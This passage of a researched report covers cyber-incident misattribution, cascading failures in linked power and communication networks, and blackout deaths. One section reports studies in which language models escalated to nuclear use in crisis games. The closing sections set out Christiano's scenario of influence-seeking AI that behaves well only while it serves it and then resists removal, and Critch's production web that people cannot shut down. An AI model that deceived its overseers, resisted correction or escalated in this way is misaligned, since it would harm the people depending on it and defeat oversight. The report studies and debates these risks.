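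More frequent accidents make each outage less suspicious, but they also make an accidental outage during a crisis more likely. If accidents occur independently, tripling their rate raises the chance of at least one in a month-long crisis from 57% to 92%. Suppose ministers order defensive measures whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 10%. Before anyone finds a login, the probability is above 10% in both crisis rows, so tripling the accidents triples the mistaken alerts. If ministers wait for 20%, they ignore the outages in the last row, including the one in seven that is a real attack.

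There are signs of both problems in the record. After the 1979 alarm, a senior State Department adviser, Marshal Shulman, complained that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them". Suspicion during a crisis is also sometimes correct. In July 2026, during the war with Iran, a memo within the US water industry linked Iran to disruptive attacks on dozens of Minnesota utilities, according to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026). The memo relied on an alert from a state intelligence centre, the kind of body that was wrong in Illinois, but simultaneous trouble at dozens of utilities is much stronger evidence of an attack than one broken pump. Still, few people would have believed that a pump burning out in Minnesota that week was an accident, even if it was.

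### Would the mistake escalate?

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the most developed argument that a civilian digital failure could be mistaken for an attack. In a 2018 article in *International Security*, he pointed out that nuclear and conventional forces share many satellites, radars and communication links. A country that attacks one of these to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. In a 2020 article in *Daedalus*, he extended the argument to cyber operations. A government that finds foreign software in one of these shared systems can't easily tell whether it is there to spy or to disable the system later, so even espionage could look like the start of an attack.

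Acton writes about deliberate operations with unintended effects. His argument applies to a civilian failure only if it disrupts something the military relies on, such as a telephone network that carries its messages or the power supply to a radar. American bases buy most of their electricity from the commercial grid, though critical sites have their own generators. A blackout that leaves warning systems running should cause much less alarm than one that disables them.

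Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*, comparing it to the stock market's flash crash. Rival military systems could react to each other faster than their commanders can follow, and turn a minor incident into a battle. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no comparable authority can halt the military systems of two countries at war.

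A power cut could start a flash war only if a military system were allowed to retaliate without a person's approval. An automatic cyber defence that counterattacks the apparent source of an intrusion would be such a system, and it might hit an innocent third country. If no system has that permission, Scharre's argument applies only after people have decided to fight. People following a checklist can also act within two minutes, as the bomber crews did in June 1980.

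Several political scientists reply that states have so far answered cyber operations with restraint. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined more than 250 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they seldom led to escalation. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. One reason for restraint may be that by the time a government knows who was responsible, the damage is repaired and the anger has faded.

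This record is reassuring about everyday hacking, which accounts for nearly all of it. Few of the operations killed anyone or blacked out a capital, and few came at the height of a military confrontation. Restraint can be weaker once fighting has begun. In May 2019, during heavy exchanges of fire with Hamas, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed the group's hackers. The 250 minor cases do not show that a major one in a crisis would end the same way, but the critics of Acton and Scharre are right that suspicion alone has not been enough.

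### Language models in crisis games

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the governments. In each one, a single model controlled eight fictional nations, which chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with one nation launching a cyberattack on another. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training escalated most severely.

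Max Lamparth and colleagues had more than 200 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis in teams, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models made similar choices overall, but they could be more aggressive, and small differences in instructions changed their behaviour.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power, and in 95% of the 21 games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the violence. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent saw only the result.

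The experiments are better evidence about AI advisers than about real leaders, so the 95% figure shouldn't be read as a forecast of what leaders would do. A model has nothing at stake, its instructions state or suggest that it is in a game, and it may have learned from fiction and strategy papers that such games end in escalation. The designer also chooses the available actions and the penalty for backing down. But if a model's advice becomes much more aggressive when someone rewords the briefing or adds a deadline, a government should know that before a crisis.

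None of these games tests whether players would mistake an accident for an attack, because the players know that the opponent has acted, even if they misjudge why. A suitable experiment would give each player an unexplained blackout, caused by an attack in some games and an accident in others. It could measure how often people and models blame the opponent, how long they wait for evidence, and whether the evidence changes their answer.

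### Human control and hotlines

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers the final decision but not the screens and reports a leader relies on, or the alerts that come before a launch.

After the false alarms of 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more but to trust the "human safeguards". The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, arguing that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious dispute. Podvig thinks the design of the warning network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than whether a person is present. In 1980, the operators had no checklist entry for a display they didn't trust.

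The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, a system from the 1980s that let a few officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike. The conditions included losing contact with the leadership and detecting nuclear explosions. A telecommunications failure could meet the first condition but not the second.

A hotline lets a country explain an accident before its rival reacts. Washington and Moscow opened one in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1976 they added an agreement on urgent "NUCFLASH" messages, published in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A hotline works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister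 declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A denial also proves little, since a guilty government would say the same, so the caller may need to share technical evidence it would rather keep secret.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China committed in writing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

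The military channel may matter more than a channel for AI incidents during an unexplained blackout. In the first hours, nobody would know whether AI was involved, so officials might not think of using the AI channel, or might disagree about whether they could.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the source for the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November. He told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

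Bessent also described its scope in two ways, once as "any military decisions" and once as only the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would not cover an automatic cyber counterattack or a raised alert, the most likely responses to a misread outage. Even the broader version would have permitted the alert of June 1980, because a person ordered the crews to their aircraft.

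## Does linking networks make collapse more likely?

*Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, is about accidents that nobody can explain in time. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Coolant escaped for more than two hours while the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply.

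Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see. It is tightly coupled if each step quickly forces the next, leaving people no time to work out what is wrong. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices help less than expected because they add more interactions. He thought nuclear and chemical plants had both properties, but that power grids were tightly coupled and fairly simple. Trading programs, home batteries and data centres have since given grids many more hidden interactions.

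Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Perrow had argued that complexity requires local freedom and tight coupling requires central command, so no organisation can satisfy both. The Berkeley group found that carrier crews switched between the two. Officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but when the deck was busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

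The dispute is hard to settle, because Perrow gave no accident rate and a long safe record may reflect luck. In 1993, Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the Berkeley view to do better, but found that the near-accidents fitted Perrow's. The Berkeley findings are also hard to apply to software agents with rival owners, because they draw on groups such as aircraft carrier crews, who train together and share a goal. No one runs joint drills for the batteries and trading programs of a hundred companies.

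### Two networks that need each other

Neither side could calculate how much coupling is too much. Physicists have tried to, using model networks made of nodes (such as power stations or computers) and the links between them. The best-known attempt, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010), pairs a power network with a communication network. Each power node needs one communication node for control, and that communication node needs the same power node for electricity, so if either fails, the other does too.

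To keep working, a node must also belong to the largest connected part of its own network, because the model counts all smaller fragments as failed. The cascade starts when some power nodes fail at random, which makes their communication partners fail too. The power network then breaks up, and the nodes in its smaller fragments fail, along with their partners. The communication network has different links, so it breaks up in different places and causes new failures in the power network. This continues until neither network breaks up further or no working nodes remain.

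When the links are random, one equation gives the outcome. Let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes left after the first failure, and *P* the share still working at the end. The number of working neighbours a node has then varies randomly around an average of *kP*, and the chance that it has none is e^(−*kP*). To survive, a node must escape the first failure and have at least one working neighbour in each network, so

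*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

For a single network the bracket isn't squared, because a node needs a working neighbour in only one network. The table shows the results for an average of four links per node.

| Nodes lost in the first failure | Still working, single network | Still working, linked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
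| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks smoothly and keeps a large connected part until it has lost 75% of its nodes. The linked pair collapses with almost no warning when it has lost about 39%, and the share of nodes still working drops from 31% to zero.

Near the threshold, a cascade can also seem to be ending before it speeds up again. If 40% of the nodes fail at first, the share still working falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four stages. Each stage removes fewer nodes than the last until the eighth, which removes about 1.4% of them. The losses then grow, and by the fifteenth stage no nodes work. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) showed in an earlier version of the paper that the number of stages rises steeply as the first failure approaches the threshold. The length of a stage is not part of the model, so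 it could be a millisecond or a day.

Linking networks also removes an advantage of having hubs, which are nodes with many connections. Hubs hold a single network together when nodes fail at random, because few of the failures hit a hub. When two networks are linked, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does.

### Partial dependence as a firebreak

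In practice, many nodes can work without a partner in the other network. A substation may have local controls, and a telephone exchange may have a generator. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore models a pair of networks in which only a fraction of the nodes in each depend on the other.

If every communication node needs the grid but only some power nodes need communications, the share of dependent power nodes determines whether collapse is abrupt or gradual. In well-connected random networks of equal density, collapse is abrupt if more than about 21% of power nodes depend on communications. Below that share, the communication network shrinks gradually to nothing as the initial failure grows. At the boundary, with four links per node, the communication network disappears when 54% of power nodes fail at the start, while about a fifth of power nodes keep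 working. Under full dependence, it disappears when 39% fail at the start.

This is the formal argument for firebreaks, such as a battery or manual control that lets a node keep working when its partner fails. Each one protects its own node, and enough of them change how the whole system fails. Separate sensors serve a similar purpose in a chemical plant's layers of protection. When dependence is below the 21% boundary, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but they don't end in a sudden collapse.

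The 21% figure applies to random networks, in which any two nodes may be neighbours. Real grids mostly link places that are close together. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) considers two square lattices, whose nodes connect only to their nearest neighbours, and finds that any dependence between them makes the collapse abrupt. With full dependence, the pair collapses when random failures remove about 17% of the nodes in both lattices, while a single lattice can lose 41%. In another 2012 study of fully dependent lattices, Wei Li, Amir Bashan and colleagues found that the collapse was gradual if each node depended on a partner within about eight steps of it. On this result, a substation would do better to rely on a nearby control room than on a data centre at the other end of the country.

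### Links that carry load

A link between networks can also help them. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) distinguishes between links that supply something a network can't do without and links that merely join two networks. A power line between neighbouring countries is mostly the second kind, since each country has its own generators and can often draw power from the other's.

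Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied links between networks with a "sandpile" model. They dropped grains of sand, representing load, on random nodes. A node that received more than it could hold passed one grain to each neighbour, which might then overflow as well. The two networks had 2,000 nodes each, and the researchers varied the chance that a node had a link to the other network.

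Raising that chance from 0.1% to about 7.5% made a cascade through more than half of one network about 70% less likely. The neighbouring network absorbed the excess and usually didn't pass it back, because most cascades are small. Beyond that level, large cascades became more common again, because they crossed between the networks more easily and because each new link let the nodes at its ends hold more sand, so more could spill. The simulated Belgian batteries also had a best level, around 200 megawatts, but the cause there was a shared price.

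The amount of linking that is best for one network may be bad for the pair. Brummitt and colleagues found that the largest cascades across both networks grew with every increase in linking, mainly because the new links added load. These cascades barely grew when they redirected existing links instead of adding new ones. The networks' owners may also want different amounts of linking. In a pair where one network's nodes had three internal links and the other's had four, large cascades were rarest in the weaker network when each node had about a 5% chance of being linked to the other network, and in the stronger one when that chance was about 30%.

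Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which are connected by eight lines. Doubling the lines to 16 reduced the largest cascades in one of the grids. But when new load was 15 times as likely to land on the other grid's nodes, the cascades arriving from that grid became as large as the first grid's own. They acknowledge that the sand representing load in their model doesn't follow the laws of electricity. A falling grain moves to a neighbouring node, while the current from a failed power line spreads over every parallel path and may overload a line hundreds of miles away.

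### Adding the physics of a grid

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) included these electrical flows. It paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communication network of similar shape. In each run, 5% of the nodes failed at random. Once a minute, a control centre read the flows from every node it could still reach and calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines.

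The researchers tried three versions of the model. In the first, communication nodes had perfect batteries and never failed. In the second, a communication node became more likely to fail as more of its local customers lost power. More linking made the grid safer in both versions, because the control centre could see and adjust more of it. In the third, a power node shut down as soon as its communication node failed, much as in Buldyrev's model, and more linking made the grid more fragile.

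The difference between these studies therefore depends largely on what a link does and what happens when it breaks.

| What a link between networks does | What happens when the other end fails | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies something essential | The node stops at once | Earlier and more abrupt collapse |
| Carries excess load | The node has to carry its own load | Fewer large cascades in each network up to a point, but larger ones across the pair |
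| Lets a control centre see and adjust the node | The node runs on local controls | Safer grid |
| Lets a control centre see and adjust the node | The node shuts down | More fragile grid |

Korkali and colleagues consider the third version unrealistic, because engineers design substations to keep working when communications fail, and most communication nodes on grid control networks have batteries. They recommend the same approach elsewhere, for example batteries for traffic signals on important roads. Such batteries might have kept some robotaxis from stalling in San Francisco in December 2025.

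Their conclusion also has limits. The simplified flow equations leave out voltage, so the model couldn't reproduce a cascade like the one in Iberia. In the model, the control centre also never makes a mistake. A broken link deprives it of information, but no link brings it a false reading or carries a harmful command. At FirstEnergy in 2003, silent alarms misled operators even though their connection to the equipment still worked.

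### Italy, 28 September 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues cited the 2003 blackout in Italy as a real example of their cascade. They wrote that power station shutdowns disabled parts of the internet, which caused more power stations to fail. Many later papers repeat the example, but the official investigation by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's system operators, gives a different account.

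According to UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), a heavily loaded Swiss line touched a tree at 03:01 and shut down. Attempts to reconnect it failed because the electrical conditions at its two ends differed too much. A second Swiss line took over much of the current, but the operators didn't know that it could bear the overload for only about 15 minutes. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss control centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to cut its imports by 300 megawatts. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but the cut was too small, and the second line hit a tree at 03:25.

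Italy lost its remaining connections to the rest of the European grid about 12 seconds later. It had been importing nearly 7,000 megawatts, a quarter of its demand. Automatic load shedding briefly stopped the fall in frequency at about 49 hertz, but more Italian power stations then disconnected for reasons specific to each station, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

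UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout: the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the overload, the instability of the Italian grid as it separated, and the upkeep of trees near the lines. It doesn't list a failure of the communication network among them, and the communication that went wrong was between people. Shutting down the pumps at Italian storage plants, which were using about 3,500 megawatts to move water uphill, would have been an adequate response, but the two operators had no formal agreement to do it. *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003*, by Johnson, adds that only one person was on duty at the Swiss centre and that the two sides later disagreed about whether the call had mentioned the failed line.

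Telephones and the internet did fail, but mostly because of the blackout. Johnson describes mobile phone masts losing power and internet sites going down as their batteries ran out. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which Buldyrev and colleagues cite for the return effect, reports that communication failures weakened the grid's control system while crews were restoring power. Korkali and colleagues also interpret the evidence as showing that the failures prolonged the blackout but did not widen it. The statement by Darius and colleagues that the communication failure made the cascade worse is therefore doubtful.

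The maps in Buldyrev's paper illustrate a cascade by joining each internet server to the nearest power station and applying the model's rules. They don't reconstruct what happened in Italy's 2003 blackout. Rosato and colleagues had modelled only the grid's effects on a 39-node network serving Italian universities and research institutes, not effects in the other direction. Grid operators generally use private networks for control.

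The blackout is better evidence about links that carry load. Connections to its neighbours gave Italy cheap power at night and access to shared reserves, but also exposed it to power-line faults caused by two trees in Switzerland. UCTE notes that Europe's grid operators had connected their networks to help each other in emergencies, and that growing cross-border trade had since pushed the lines closer to their limits. Italy's separation from the rest of the European grid also protected that grid, which stayed up. The blackout did not involve AI, and UCTE analysed physical flows without tracing the individual trades behind them.

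### When the nodes can learn

In all these models, a node is passive and works until something breaks it. A software agent may instead notice that a neighbour is in difficulty and stop trading with it, which protects the agent's owner but can make the neighbour fail sooner. It may find another supplier, which repairs the network, or overloads the new supplier if many agents choose the same one. It can also keep running while making bad decisions, which these models can't represent because their nodes are either on or off.

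Shared software undermines the assumption that the first failures are random. If half the nodes in Buldyrev's model ran the same program, one faulty update could disable them all, well above the 39% whose loss destroys the linked pair of networks. A map of the network's links wouldn't show the shared program. Thapa and colleagues warn more generally that shared AI models and synchronised automation can open paths for a cascade that purely physical models don't show. They define this risk but don't measure it.

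Researchers have added some of the missing behaviour. In 2016 Matías Di Muro and colleagues modelled repairs during the cascade by restoring failed nodes next to the surviving part of each network. The pair of networks recovered completely if the repair rate was above a critical value, but otherwise still collapsed abruptly. Brummitt and colleagues considered what self-interested owners would want, though the owners in their model don't act during a cascade. The control centre in the Polish model does act, but it is a single program that has one goal and always makes the right decision.

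Studies of interacting agents have the opposite gap. The players that Lips and Lens simulated learn from experience, and the language models in the beer game respond to each other's orders, but neither group is connected to a second network that could fail. No widely used model yet combines learning agents that have rival owners with the electrical flows their decisions cause. Korkali and colleagues published their code, so a researcher could replace the single control centre with several competing agents and test whether linking the networks still makes the grid safer.

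## How much harm would follow if a failure got through?

Network models count the nodes that stop working, which is a poor guide to how many people would be hurt. Deaths and recovery time are more useful measures of harm.

| Level | Deaths | Time to recover | Where help comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accident | Under 100 | Hours to weeks | The same country |
| National disaster | 100 to 10 million | Days to months | Other countries |
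| Global catastrophe | Over 10 million | Months to years | Almost nowhere |

The boundaries between these categories are conventions. The researchers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2008 that an event killing 10 million people would count as a global catastrophe and one killing 10,000 would not. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls a national power outage "catastrophic", the highest of its five impact levels, but on this scale it would be a national disaster.

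### Counting the deaths from a blackout

Few death certificates mention a power cut. BuzzFeed News describes Julius Gonzales, an 80-year-old Texan who found his dialysis clinic closed for lack of power in February 2021 and died the next morning in a freezing home. His death certificate listed cardiovascular disease as the cause. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths. They use data from other periods to predict how many people would normally have died during the power cut, then subtract that number from the actual deaths.

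New York City lost power on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 and had it fully restored by the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Anderson and Bell (2012) modelled the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends, and estimated about 90 excess deaths from the blackout. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by 25%. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout did not merely bring deaths forward by a few days.

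A winter storm disabled gas equipment and power stations in Texas in February 2021. More than two-thirds of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The state counted 246 deaths, close to two-thirds of them from hypothermia, as The Texas Tribune (2022) reported. That count includes only deaths that a medical examiner or coroner linked to the storm. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978, by comparing the worst week with long-term and seasonal trends and leaving out deaths from Covid-19. The statistician Ariel Karlinsky estimated 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022).

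Two comparisons suggest that the outages contributed to these deaths, though the cold alone might have caused many of them. Deaths did not jump in neighbouring states that had the storm but kept their power. Within Texas, *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found higher mortality in the 231 nursing homes that reported losing power or water than in the others.

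The toll of the 2025 Iberian blackout is less certain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated expected deaths with the most accurate of three models trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024. Spain had an estimated 167 more deaths than expected over three days (range 28 to 300), although officials had confirmed only seven deaths from the blackout. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the excess. Over the full week, Spain's excess fell to 72, with a range that included zero, so some of those who died may have been frail enough to die within days anyway. Portugal had no clear increase.

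Spain's official monitoring system produced a similar estimate of 147 excess deaths, but with a range of −35 to 330. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) notes that comparable rises had occurred in earlier years and doesn't attribute the deaths to the blackout. The outage also interrupted death reporting for several days.

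| Outage | Time without power | Excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 3 |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to about a day | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 42 hours on average | 702 | 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months in many areas | 2,975 | 900 |

The Puerto Rican figure covers the six months after Hurricane Maria and includes people the storm itself killed. The government's first count was 64. Investigators have not attributed any of these outages to AI.

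The harm from a power outage depends on the weather as well as how long it lasts. Texas was freezing during its outage, while Spain had mild spring weather. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that outages in the Tokyo area had little effect on deaths.

### When the reserves run out

A short outage mostly kills people who are already ill or who use makeshift heating, lighting or power. Four of the eight deaths officially reported in the Iberian outage involved fumes or fires from these makeshift sources. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists other likely causes, including stopped lifts, slow ambulances, closed pharmacies and medical equipment without power. In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electrical medical equipment.

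As an outage continues, services that kept running at first start to fail. Many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours. In New York, buildings of more than six floors need electric pumps to supply drinking water. Hospitals have generators and fuel for days, but most filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity.

Suppose a city has 200 essential generators, each with a two-day tank, so they need 100 refills a day. If the working tankers can make only 40 deliveries a day, they can keep just 80 generators running. Nothing seems wrong for the first two days, and then 120 hospitals, water works and telephone exchanges lose power within a short time.

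Thomas Petermann and colleagues studied an outage of this kind for the German parliament in 2011. They expected communications to break down quickly, health care to be severely impaired within days, and most critical care to be impossible after a week, though emergency wells would still supply some water. *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls their book the most comprehensive analysis its author had found.

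British officials assumed in the 2023 risk register that restoring power after a total failure could take up to seven days, according to Professional Security. Recovery from a major disruption to water and sewage could take several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The 2026 guide mentions evacuation as an option if hundreds of thousands of customers lose water or an outage lasts for weeks.

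Estimates of deaths from very long outages are much less reliable. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attack, told Congress that about 30 million Americans, a tenth of the population, might survive in a rural economy if the country lost its infrastructure. He acknowledged that nobody had experienced such a loss.

The measured death rate in Puerto Rico was 900 per million. At that rate, a similar disaster would kill about 54,000 of the 60 million people in Spain and Portugal. Worldwide, it would kill about 7 million, still short of a global catastrophe. But the rate is probably too low for a global failure, because ships and aircraft kept bringing Puerto Rico food, fuel and generators from places that had power. The death rate would depend heavily on how much of the world still worked, and could be far higher if every country needed help at once.

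### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total grid collapse, operators begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, such as a hydropower plant that opens its water valves using batteries. This is called a black start. The plant sends power along a line to a larger station, which then starts, and operators reconnect customers in small blocks.

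Each step in restarting a power grid can undo the previous ones. If an isolated section that has been restarted supplies 200 megawatts and operators add a 50-megawatt district, demand rises by a quarter at once, and the frequency may fall far enough to shut the whole section down again. Refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours also start together, so the district may draw more power than it did before the blackout. Connecting a long line with few customers raises the voltage. Once several sections are stable, operators have to synchronize them before joining them.

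Spain and Portugal had an advantage because France and Morocco still had power and could help restart the Spanish grid from its edges. Even so, some generating units meant to start without outside power failed to do so, and communication problems hampered the restoration, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. *Blackout in Spain* reports that 55% of Spain's supply was back by 22:55, more than ten hours after the collapse. The last customers waited about 17 hours for power, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

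The restart took hours instead of months because most of the equipment was intact. Operators can close the breaker on an undamaged line in seconds. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build it to order. A new one often takes more than a year to arrive, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two to four years. Relays that disconnect equipment can widen a blackout, but they can also shorten it by protecting transformers that are slow to replace.

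A grid can usually survive the loss of one transformer. A transformer failure in west London in March 2025 blacked out the area around Heathrow airport, according to KeyFacts Energy, but the rest of the city kept its power. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California, and the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power during almost four weeks of repairs. But if utilities lost dozens of transformers in several regions, they would run out of both alternative routes and spares.

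### From national disaster to global catastrophe

An emergent software failure that blacked out one country would probably not kill over 10 million people unless it had further effects, such as striking many other countries at the same time, destroying equipment, disabling the tools needed for repairs, or starting a war.

Connected grids can fail together, and Practical Engineering (2022) notes that this affects everyone on the grid. In July 2012, a blackout in India hit areas where more than 600 million people lived, though operators restored most of the supply within about a day.

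Separate grids limit how far such a collapse can spread. The lines to France disconnected automatically in April 2025, which kept the rest of Europe supplied. The United States has several grids, and the Strategic National Risk Assessment (2015) found no scenario for a national grid failure short of "apocalyptic events". But separation also limits how much power a grid can import in an emergency, and in 2021 Texas could get little from its neighbours.

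Grids are also unlikely to collapse together by coincidence. According to UKERC, one or two major outages occur worldwide each year. If they occur independently at a rate of 1.5 a year, the chance that another starts in the week after any given outage is about 3%. Simultaneous collapses on several continents would almost certainly have a common cause.

Shared software could cause failures in several countries' grids at once, even if the grids aren't electrically connected. The faulty CrowdStrike update reached computers around the world in 2024, but it didn't black out a grid. Differences between relays, power stations and control systems make it harder for one fault to disable them all. That protection weakens if different machines take instructions from agents built on the same AI model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when such agents share an error, operators may mistake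 their agreement for evidence that they are right.

Software can destroy electrical equipment. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid. But engineers chose those commands to cause damage, and programs that trade power don't have access to a generator's breakers. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that British officials thought a cyberattack on the electricity network might be quicker to fix than an attack with conventional weapons.

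Losing digital tools would slow repairs, because crews need telephones, maps of the network and current readings. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, workers restored power within about six hours by driving to substations and closing breakers by hand. They still had manual switches and knew how to use them. USENIX's *ACME* describes how automation takes over the easy tasks, leaving people to do the hard ones with little practice. The remaining software can also hinder repairs. Woods (2025) presented findings from aviation that automated systems can override a crew's attempts to recover and can hide faults in other automated systems.

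If a failure led to war, the war could kill tens of millions of people even if the failure itself killed nobody. No known civilian software failure has led to a war.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that society could come to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover from many systems failing at once. He called this a "correlated automation failure".

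In Christiano's account, developers train AI by searching through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence, and these would also score well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well for as long as that served them. People would fix the small failures they noticed, but might then get no medium-sized warning that would justify expensive precautions.

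Once humanity could no longer recover from a widespread failure, these systems would gain more by preparing for the aftermath than by cooperating. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would malfunction and make the disturbance worse. Other systems would then face conditions unlike those they were trained on and fail too, and frightened people would add to the disorder. He doubts that unaided humans could withstand this without a large and expensive effort beforehand to reduce their dependence on automated systems.

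Ordinary programs that shared a weakness could fail together, and people who depended on them would suffer the same shortages, so the cascade doesn't require AI with hidden aims. Influence-seeking matters more during recovery. A utility can repair or replace a broken program, but people might be unable to remove capable systems that resist them.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police each other. Wei Dai replied that if nobody learned to align AI with human intentions, systems able to benefit from a collapse would probably become strong enough to cause one eventually.

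Carl Shulman objected in the discussion of Christiano's essay that partial loss of control would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and reverse the damage. Christiano thought that in the median outcome people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a slower route that is closer to an emergent failure, since no single agent has to cause it. In his scenario, companies adopt software that manages their staff and finances, and those that automate most win business from the rest. Eventually, mining, construction, utility and robotics companies form a "production web" whose members trade with each other and need no human workers.

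The web supplies people with cheap goods, so courts find little harm to punish, and regulators can't follow its transactions. By the time people agree that it is working against them, they depend on it for basic needs and can't shut it down. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. Critch argues that competition would drive this process whichever job companies automated first, so correcting one company or AI system wouldn't stop it.

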